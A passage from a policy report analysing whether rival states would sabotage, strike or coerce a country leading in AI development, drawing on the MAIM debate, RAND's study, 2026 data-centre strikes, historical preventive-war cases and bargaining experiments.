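Mueller stresses that governments will act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly believed a rival would soon be safe from retaliation would feel the same pressure to act as one that was right. Governments can also underestimate the threat. According to IAPS, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt the US government's ability to control and use an AGI built by a private company.

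Russia's response to American missile defence shows how a government can react to a weak threat. The 44 American interceptors could not come close to stopping a full Russian attack, but Fearon notes that worries about missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's development of new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. Russia built more weapons but did not attack. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all now upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

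Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrents to give themselves less time to decide and to rely more on launching missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a nuclear war. This danger could arise years before anyone builds a system capable of a disarming strike, and even if nobody ever does.

This makes it harder to argue that a country should race. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. A rival would also have most to fear under those conditions. If Fearon is right and the conditions don't hold, the rival has little reason to attack, but the leader also has much less to gain from being first.

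The dilemma doesn't always hold, because a lead can be worth pursuing even when its chance of producing a decisive advantage is too low to provoke an attack. Suppose the leader gives up 1 unit of value by racing and would gain 10 units from a decisive advantage, and the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of such an advantage is above one in three. If both sides agree on the odds, racing is worthwhile when the chance is above one in ten, so the leader can benefit from racing without being attacked when the chance is between one in ten and one in three.

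But the two sides may estimate this chance differently. A leader might put it at 5 percent and race anyway for commercial reasons, while its rival puts it at 50 percent and attacks to prevent an advantage the leader never expected to have. Boasting about the military value of AI makes such an attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which may help build support for AI at home but gives Beijing a reason to raise its estimate.

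## What the rival could do: sabotage, strikes, coercion or waiting

A rival that fears the leader's AI could sabotage the project in secret, attack it openly, threaten something else the leader values, or let the leader go first and copy the result. Fear of the leader gives the rival a reason to attack, but attacking makes sense only if some attack would leave it better off than the best peaceful option.

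### When sabotage is worth the risk

In the first worked example, the rival could count on at least 3 while the two sides were level, but on only 1 once the leader raced. Sabotage that ended the race for good would therefore recover about 2. Suppose an operation has a 30 percent chance of doing this, costs 0.1 to mount and has a 5 percent chance of escalating into a conflict that costs the rival 8. Its value is

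0.3 × 2 − 0.1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.1

The operation is barely worthwhile. If it recovers only 1, because the leader repairs the damage and carries on, its value falls to −0.2 and the rival should leave the project alone. The operation also stops being worthwhile if the chance of success is below 25 percent or the chance of escalation is above about 6 percent. No government could estimate these chances that precisely, so a decision this close would depend on guesswork.

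The rival may also doubt that the lead is dangerous. If it sees an even chance that the lead would do it no harm, the average amount it recovers is again halved, and acting now is worth −0.2. Waiting to learn more, then acting only if the danger is real, is worth 0.05. If sabotage will be impossible by then, waiting is worth 0, which is still better than acting now. With these numbers, the prospect of losing the chance to sabotage later justifies acting early only if the rival is more than about 83 percent sure that the danger is real.

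### Secret and open attacks

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and corrupting models and ends with destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Secret sabotage is near the bottom. It appeals to a rival mainly because a leader that doesn't know who attacked it will find it hard to retaliate. But the leader might blame the wrong country, and an attack that nobody admits to is a poor warning.

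It is unclear how long secret sabotage would delay the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. Wildeford and Delaney, responding to an earlier version of the case for deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that cyberattacks might not stop a project completely and that developers could move their work elsewhere. If the leader kept recovering, the rival would have to keep attacking. Ten operations that each had a 5 percent chance of escalating would have about a 40 percent chance of escalating at least once.

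An open cyberattack could do more damage, because the attacker wouldn't have to stay hidden, and it would show the leader that the rival was serious. But the leader would also know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If escalation meant nuclear war, and the rival's loss were 1,000 instead of 8, a one-in-2,000 chance of escalation would cancel the gain from the operation above.

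Missile or drone strikes would be the most visible option. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Wildeford and Delaney think a determined military programme might manage it, or might spread its work over many sites. A leader's efforts to protect its secrets could make strikes more attractive, because tight security probably requires concentrating the project in very few places, as Katzke and Futerman observe. But even a strike with an 80 percent chance of ending the race, and the same small direct losses, would be worthwhile only if the chance of escalation was below about 19 percent, which seems optimistic for an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

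Attacking the power supply instead would not be much safer. It could cut power to homes and hospitals, and the leader might take it for the start of a general war. Some data centres also get their power from nearby nuclear plants.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Two recent wars provide some evidence about strikes. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud computing companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn's (2026) *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude,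 but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations.

Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in October. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) lists three belonging to the technology company Yandex, one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had practised for losing one data centre, but not three in four days. Sberbank said its services were running normally, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Sberbank's data centre was due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027.

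These attacks show that large data centres are easy to damage, but the delay they caused is harder to judge. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), the sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months. If all of that capacity stayed offline for six months, Russia would lose as much computing as all its data centres provide in about 20 days. The actual loss of general services was smaller, since the companies had restored most of them by November. Yandex had also recovered about 97 percent of the affected customer data.

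The damage to Russian AI may be worse than it looks from these figures. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers, and according to Reuters, neither Yandex nor Sberbank would say whether the attacks had damaged any supercomputers. Most of the experts in the ABC News report expected repairs to take months, if not years. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to replace its American chips. The United States would find it easier to replace chips, unless it had also lost its supply from Taiwan.

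An attack on a leader with many more data centres would have to be far larger. To cancel the seven-month American lead that Pimpale assumes, China would have to put about 58 percent of American computing capacity out of action for a year, if progress depended only on computing power. It might need to disable less if a few sites did most of the important work, but it would first have to identify them.

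The victims of the 2026 attacks also adapted. Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that most customers resumed work using data centres in other regions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* describes Russian companies looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine already keeps critical data in allied countries. To destroy such backups, an attacker would have to bomb countries outside the war.

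These strikes are weak evidence of whether a state at peace would attack to prevent a shift in power. Iran was already at war with the United States, and Ukraine with Russia, when they struck data centres. Ukraine said it was retaliating for Russian attacks on its own data sites, although Reuters took the targets as a sign that it also wanted to hold back Russian AI. Russia was not about to take the lead in AI. Sberbank puts its lag behind the United States and China at up to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years.

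Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres are also weak evidence about whether such attacks lead to escalation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine had already been bombing its oil refineries, so the strikes were not the large new step that a Chinese missile strike on Virginia would be.

The attacks may have more influence on where companies build. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that war insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive and that a huge AI campus Iran had threatened, planned for the United Arab Emirates, is reportedly under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if fighting resumed. The threat of attack therefore seems to have some effect on investment in exposed places, but a leader that can build at home could move the project there.

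### Pressure over Taiwan and chips

The rival could try to stop the leader from getting hardware for new data centres instead of damaging existing ones. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. For China, the obvious place to do this is Taiwan. China could threaten to interrupt trade with the island unless the United States slowed its AI development, and increase the pressure gradually.

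Cutting off the leader's supply of new chips would work slowly. Suppose the leader's computing power would otherwise double in ten months. After a complete cut-off of that length, the leader would have half the computing power it had planned on, but no less than it started with. Chips already on the way would reduce the effect further. The rival would therefore need to act well before the leader's system was finished, when the evidence of danger would be weaker. Strikes could still work later, because they destroy chips the leader already has.

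Coercion also requires that the leader can show it has complied. If China couldn't tell whether an American project had stopped, it would not know when to lift the pressure, and Washington would have less reason to give in. Checks good enough to end the crisis would also help with an ordinary agreement on restraint, so a rival with such checks may not need the threat.

China and the United States already disagree about Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, which suggests China might hold out longer than the United States if it cares more about the island. But if both governments believed that the future of AI depended on Taiwan's factories, both would care a great deal. A blockade meant to slow a data centre project could then start a larger war than an attack on the project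 itself would.

### Stealing, copying and waiting

The rival could also let the leader do the expensive work and then catch up. Wildeford and Delaney, who put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. IAPS expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects, which would help China copy methods as well as models. But if Chinese doubts about language models are mistaken, China may have spent its time on other designs and have more catching up to do.

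Theft can be worth more to the rival than sabotage even if it recovers less. Suppose stealing the leader's model has a 50 percent chance of recovering 1 unit and a 1 percent chance of causing the same damaging escalation. The expected gain is 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 for the operation and 0.08 for the escalation risk leaves 0.32, about three times the value of sabotage. Sabotage may also make theft harder by prompting the leader to close the security gaps the thief was using.

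Finally, the rival could make the lead less dangerous without narrowing it, by strengthening its nuclear deterrent with some of the methods Fearon suggests. This would protect what the rival has most reason to fight for, though it would not give the rival a share of the new wealth or help it much in a conventional war. The table compares the main options. Its entries are rough judgements, since there is no public record of one nuclear power attacking another's most advanced AI project to preserve the balance of power.

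| Option | Chance of success | Effect on the lead | Cost before escalation | Deniability | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | uncertain | delay of perhaps weeks or months | low | fairly high | moderate |
| Open cyberattack | uncertain | delay of perhaps months | low to moderate | low | high |
| Strikes on data centres or power | high for one site, low for a whole programme | delay of months, or longer if chips are scarce | high | almost none | very high |
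| Pressure over Taiwan or chips | uncertain | slower growth in computing | very high | almost none | very high |
| Stealing or copying | fairly high | smaller gap | low | fairly high | low |
| Strengthening its own deterrent | fairly high | same gap, less danger | moderate to high | rarely matters | low to moderate |

The peaceful options look better in most respects. The case for attack is strongest for a rival that can't copy the leader quickly and doesn't trust its own deterrent, and China seems better placed on both counts. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example of a state with a weak AI programme that might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But Russia also has a very large nuclear arsenal to protect itself.

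### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, whereas this report has so far treated sabotage as something that happens after deterrence fails. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

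Wildeford and Delaney set out the reasoning in four steps. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all other states. China would rather risk war than let the United States do this. The United States would rather accept limits on AI than fight China. Both sides therefore settle for slower AI development and avoid war. This is close to Debs and Monteiro's argument that a visible race should not lead to war.

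MAIM only partly resembles mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer two of the objections in Wildeford and Delaney's essay. They argue that the rival doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it acts first. The leader also doesn't need to know who sabotaged the project, because the prospect of losing it can deter the leader regardless of who is responsible.

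Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the temptation to attack exists with or without their proposal, and that an unmanaged race could end in panic and war. They want states to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, use milder forms of sabotage before harsher ones, and open their projects to some inspection. They also want states not to protect their projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. In time, the threat of sabotage could help enforce a formal agreement, because a state that broke it would expect to lose its project.

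#### Where would the line be?

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a leader could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. They add that a threat can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly what would provoke one, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

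The proposed line seems hard to observe. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, got widely varying estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign spy would usually know less. AI's share of research is also growing gradually, so a company could get very close to full automation without an obvious moment of crossing the line.

How long a rival can wait depends on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If those projections are right, a rival could wait for fairly clear evidence. Otherwise it would have to set its threshold for acting much earlier, at activities that many companies already carry out for ordinary commercial reasons.

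#### Would anyone believe the threat?

A rival that threatens sabotage also has to fear the leader's response. Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case Washington could ignore the threat. They also argued in 2025 that most people saw training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expected that norm to change as governments came to understand the stakes. The norm has since weakened, at least in wartime, but as a result of wars fought over other issues.

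Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter the leader. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a leader that gives in loses its programme, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. Suppose the leader would gain 4 from an undisturbed race and lose 1 if sabotage succeeded. If sabotage has a 30 percent chance of success, racing is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5, so the leader races. Sabotage would need a success rate above 80 percent to deter it. The sabotage in the first example would therefore be worthwhile for the rival but would not deter this leader, so the leader would race and the rival would sabotage its programme.

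Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the leader races anyway. The leader would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored milder attacks and refused all talks, its rivals would learn that it was hostile. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time and information, but a weaker case for stability, because a rival newly convinced of the leader's hostility has more reason to attack more harshly.

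#### Should the leader stay vulnerable?

MAIM also requires the leader to stay vulnerable to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if advanced projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the rival would have only missiles left to threaten them with, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A leader that gradually protected its project would remove the rival's safest options first, and the rival might use those options before it lost them.

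RAND's study of preventive attack gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to spread AI work over protected data centres with spare capacity so that no single attack would achieve much (reported in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Both recommendations could be right at different times. Protection that is already in place when the race begins gives the rival no reason to fear that its chance to attack is running out, while adding the same protection during a crisis might provoke an attack.

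Wildeford and Delaney describe a third strategy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. The strategy might well defeat the rival's threats, but it would also leave a frightened rival with less information and fewer mild options. It is therefore hard to recommend to a leading country whose rival would have accepted mutual restraint.

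### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash's study for RAND is less interested in designing a deterrent than in asking when states would really attack. According to Clark's account, it identifies four variables:

- how large and how fast a shift in power the state expects
- how well the available attacks would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how inevitable the state thinks a conflict with its rival is, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands

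The variables fit the options above quite well. Secret sabotage scores well on cost and badly on effectiveness, while strikes do roughly the reverse.

Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. Their view that war is unlikely is understandable, because an attack would require leaders to believe four things at once: that AGI was coming, that it would leave them at the mercy of an enemy set on destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that using force would not lead to a general war that was just as bad. If leaders had a 50 percent chance of holding each belief, independently of the others, they would hold all four about 6 percent of the time. The first two probably go together, which would raise the figure, but the last two may be much less likely than 50 percent, particularly between nuclear powers. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the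 Next Big War*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND later listed preventive war as one of the possible paths to conflict.

According to the study, the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark concludes from this that teaching politicians how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, because a government that did not understand the danger would have no reason to negotiate limits.

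### When the leader is the one that attacks

The study's other main finding is that an attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates the argument because a leader that has AGI may also be tempted to attack, before its rival catches up and the advantage disappears.

The leader could be more tempted to attack to protect its AGI monopoly than the rival was to attack earlier. Before anyone has AGI, the rival can only guess how powerful it will be, while a leader that has it can see what it does. The leader may also have better weapons by then. Suppose the rival sees a 40 percent chance that the other side's AGI would do it 10 units of harm, and its attack has a 30 percent chance of working. Attacking would prevent 1.2 units of harm on average. Suppose the leader later sees a 90 percent chance that losing its monopoly would do it 10 units of harm, and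 its attack has a 60 percent chance of working. Attacking would prevent 5.4 units on average. If attacking does either side 3 units of harm, only the leader attacks.

In practice, the leader might be less tempted to attack. Sharing AGI with a rival would often be far less bad for it than being the only one without AGI, since sharing would leave the two near parity. In the same example, the leader would not attack if its loss from no longer having a monopoly were less than about 5.6. That loss would probably be greater for an expansionist leader than for one that only wanted to be safe.

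The possibility of such an attack makes waiting less attractive to the rival. Earlier, copying the leader looked like the rival's best option, with a value of 0.32. A further 4 percent chance that the leader would attack to stop the rival from catching up, again with a loss of 8, would reduce that value to zero. A rival that expected this might turn to sabotage while the leader was still building its system, even if it trusted the leader not to attack a rival that stayed behind.

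## What history, experiments and war games show

No state is known to have attacked another over a lead in AI, so the closest evidence comes from the history of earlier shifts in power, experiments in which people bargain for small sums of money, and war games in which officials and experts act out a crisis.

### Statistics on preventive attack

Nuclear weapons programmes are a useful comparison, because an enemy can attack them before they produce a weapon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, happened during wars that had started for other reasons, so they are weak evidence of what a state at peace would do.

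In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled a data set of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear infrastructure. They found that states were more likely to attack if they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

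One of the study's measures of threat is violent conflict between the two states. Its estimated effect is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers reproduced both figures from the original data. An effect 2.8 times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

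The finding about retaliation probably doesn't mean that fear of war would fail to restrain an AI rival, because most of the targets were countries that could not destroy the attacker. Iraq could never have done to Israel what the United States could do to China. Including attacks that a state only considered may also make deterrence look weaker than it is. Discussing an attack carries little risk, and the threat of retaliation may matter most when a leader has to give the order.

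The theory is difficult to test more broadly because preventive war depends on what leaders expect, while most data record only the power that states already had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to stand in for leaders' expectations. When one state's expected future chance of winning a war against another rose, the other state became more likely to start one. This supports the general theory of preventive war, though a model fitted to past changes in power may be a poor guide to how leaders would react to a sudden breakthrough in AI.

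The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known count of such cases. He found 16 in the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged an established one, and 12 of them ended in war, as Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) report in *War and Peace*. Only two of the 16, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990, belong to the nuclear age, and both stayed peaceful. The count also includes wars that the rising power started, which are not preventive in the sense used here. Other scholars dispute that such rivalries inevitably lead to war.

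### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Individual cases can show whether the two sides had an alternative to the attack. In the AI argument, the target is the leader, which has rejected limits its rival would have accepted. The table compares that situation with seven historical cases.

| State considering attack | Target | Would the target have accepted limits? | Did it have nuclear weapons? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
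| Japan, 1941 | United States | it had, until Japan left the naval treaties | no | attack |
| United States, 1945–54 | Soviet Union | not with the inspections Washington wanted | from 1949 | no attack |
| United States, 1963–64 | China | probably not | from October 1964 | no attack |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China | probably not | yes, a small arsenal | threats, then talks |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq | on paper | no | air strike |
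| Israel, 2007 | Syria | on paper | no | air strike |
| Israel and United States, 2025 | Iran | it had, from 2015 | no | air strikes |

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq had formally accepted limits by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and letting international inspectors visit the reactor, but Israel did not trust those checks. The raid succeeded militarily. Iraq then put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, however, and inspectors discovered its full size only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's later cheating suggests that the checks were too weak, although the raid gave Iraq another reason to cheat. An attack on an AI leader's most visible data centres might likewise push its project into places that are harder to find.

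Syria had joined the same treaty but kept its reactor secret, so nobody could negotiate limits on it. Israel bombed the site in September 2007 and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. The case is fairly good evidence that a secretive attacker and an embarrassed target can avoid escalation. A country that had told the world about its leading AI project would find it harder to pretend that an attack on it had not happened.

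Iran is the most relevant of the three, because it had accepted limits that others could check. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, it restricted its uranium enrichment and allowed extensive inspections. When the United States withdrew in 2018, inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran then exceeded them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. Israel attacked in June 2025, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later.

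The strikes damaged Iran's facilities, but Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, which left outsiders less sure where its enriched uranium was. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war again. The case suggests that abandoning a working agreement can revive the motive for preventive attack. However, one of the eventual attackers had abandoned this agreement, whereas in the AI argument the leader refuses restraint and then becomes the target. By 2025, Israel's wars since 2023 had also weakened Iran's allies and air defences, which made an attack easier.

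A preventive attacker can also be wrong about its target, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003. According to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Better tools for sabotage might therefore lead to more attacks on AI projects that pose no danger.

### Attacks that nuclear powers considered and rejected

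The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. The Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech, and Truman said publicly that the United States did not believe in preventive war. In a secret policy review that year, officials had rejected the idea partly on moral grounds. They also doubted that atomic bombs alone would make the Soviet Union surrender, and expected that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Europe and Asia.

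This resembles the AI case in one respect, because in 1946 the state that stood to lose its advantage had offered the rising state mutual restraint. The American plan would have put atomic energy under an international authority that could carry out inspections. The Soviet Union refused and proposed banning the weapons before inspections began. Its objection was understandable, since the American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Although its offer had been refused and its advantage was about to end, the United States did not launch an attack that looked unlikely to be decisive.

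American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In 1963 an American envoy raised the idea of joint action with Moscow, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. China had denounced the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, so it probably would not have accepted limits. But its first bombs could not reach American cities, and the immediate shift in power was much smaller than the one people fear from AI.

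In these two cases, the United States could have attacked before its opponent had nuclear weapons. A leader in AI would already have them, so the closest match is the Soviet Union's dispute with China in 1969. After deadly fighting on the border that March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time in October, and they agreed to talks. The Soviet Union never attacked. China's small nuclear arsenal may have deterred it, but so may China's huge army and the prospect of American disapproval.

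Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every kind of attack. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in 1969, and Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks and used them to hit long-range Russian bombers at their bases. None of these attacks led to nuclear war. A rival might see sabotage of an AI project, or a strike on one data centre, as closer to these limited attacks than to the disarming strike that the Soviet Union considered.

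The lack of preventive attacks on nuclear powers also does not prove that the risk is small. If historians found ten crises in which a state seriously considered such an attack but did not carry it out, the true chance of an attack could still be as high as 26 percent per crisis (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). With five crises, the limit would be 45 percent. These figures assume that a future crisis over AI would resemble the earlier ones.

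### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the clearest case of pressure giving a country reason to attack before its position worsened. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which cut off the oil within weeks. Japan had enough in storage for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. The United States was also building a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944.

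Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and inflict enough losses that Washington would settle. They did not expect to conquer the United States, and several doubted that they could win a long war. Washington had meant the embargo to restrain Japan, but it gave Japan a reason to attack before its oil ran out. A state can therefore attack even when it thinks its chances are poor, if it thinks they will soon be worse.

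The oil embargo on Japan is an uncomfortable precedent for American controls on AI chips, which might also persuade a rival that its position can only get worse. But the parallel is loose. Without oil, Japan could not have used the ships and aircraft it already had, whereas chip controls mostly slow the growth of China's computing power. China also makes some chips of its own, and its nuclear deterrent does not depend on imported ones.

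The case fits the argument about an unneeded lead less well. The United States had accepted mutual restraint in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave them. Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China. In November 1941 it offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, but Washington also wanted it out of China. Accepting this offer might have delayed the war, though the American fleet would have kept growing.

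Japan in 1941 therefore supports the earlier suspicion that expansionist rivals are more willing to fight than security-seeking ones. The case is good evidence that a closing window of opportunity can push a state into a desperate war, but weaker evidence about a rival that would have been content with mutual restraint.

### Laboratory tests of the commitment problem

Historians can't test whether a United States able to bind itself would have avoided war in 1941, but experimenters can change one condition at a time. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) did this to separate the two main explanations for war between rational states, the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased how often players fought, while private information made no significant difference when power was due to shift. If real governments behaved similarly, a leading state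 that only made its AI programme more transparent would leave most of its rival's motive for attack in place.

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* reports the experiment that follows Fearon's model most closely. In each period, pairs of students divided a prize worth about a dollar. The rising player proposed a split, and the declining player could accept it or fight. Fighting cost each player 20 cents, and a lottery then gave the winner the whole prize in every later period. The rising player had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70 percent chance from then on.

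After every period, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 70 percent in one version of the game and 30 percent in the other. This chance serves as the discount factor in Fearon's formula. With a 70 percent chance, the formula predicts that the declining player will always fight in the first period. With a 30 percent chance, the rising player should offer 73 cents and the declining player should accept. Each version had 36 students, who played one round of games against everyone else in their session and then a second. The table shows how often declining players rejected the opening offer in the second round.

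| Opening offers | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% rejected | 51% rejected |
| At least 50 cents | 61% rejected | 45% rejected |
| At least 70 cents | 61% rejected | 35% rejected |

Players fought more when they were more likely to face the consequences of the shift, as the theory predicts. The evidence is strongest for generous offers. Across all offers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, even on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the first round, before the students had much practice, the overall rejection rates were almost identical (54 and 55 percent).

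Fearon's formula did much worse at predicting how often people would fight. More than a third of offers led to peace where it predicts certain war, and half led to a fight where it predicts peace. Those fights happened partly because rising players offered only 63 cents on average, which gave declining players good reason to reject many offers. Low offers don't explain all the fighting, since declining players also rejected about a third of the offers of 70 cents or more.

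Tingley also ran the 70 percent version with students in a game theory class, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject the opening offer, but the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. The result is too uncertain to establish that understanding the situation better makes people readier to fight, though it would be a little worrying if it did.

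The result on continuing play is surprising because researchers usually expect long relationships to encourage cooperation. For a declining state, though, a longer future means more years under worse terms. A government that plans decades ahead might therefore fear a rival's AI lead more than a government focused on the next election would. Tingley's experiment shows that patience can make the commitment problem worse, but it didn't test what happens when the problem goes away, because no promise was binding in either version of the game.

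*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested this with a two-stage game. At each stage, two players divide a pie worth 1. If they fight at either stage, the winner takes both pies and each player pays the cost of fighting. The declining player is stronger at first and weaker later. If that player has an 80 percent chance of winning at first and the cost is 0.3, fighting is worth 1.3 (80 percent of 2, minus 0.3). Peace is worth at most 1, because the rising player can offer at most the whole first pie and will then keep the second. If the cost were 0.7, fighting would be worth only 0.9, and a large enough first offer would keep the peace.

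The researchers compared a game in which theory predicts war with several altered versions. Players fought less when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could commit in advance to an offer for the second stage, when the players could message each other before the game, and when they kept the same partner throughout. Most of the differences were fairly small. In theory, the commitment should turn certain war into certain peace, but in the laboratory it only reduced the fighting.

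Very high costs had a stronger effect and almost eliminated preventive war, provided the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage. This result is encouraging, and it is probably the most relevant one for nuclear-armed states. But a leader that relied on the horror of nuclear war to deter its rival, and offered nothing, would not have the combination of high costs and a maximum offer that worked in the experiment.

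Economic growth may also matter. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, two players split a pie equally in each of 21 periods unless one of them challenged the split. A challenge shrank the pie and divided what was left according to relative strength. The rising player's strength grew from 0.2 to 0.8. The pie grew in one version, shrank in another and stayed constant in the rest, but its total over the 21 periods was the same in every version. Theory predicts a challenge in the first eight periods, when the established player is much stronger, and in the last eight, when the rising player is.

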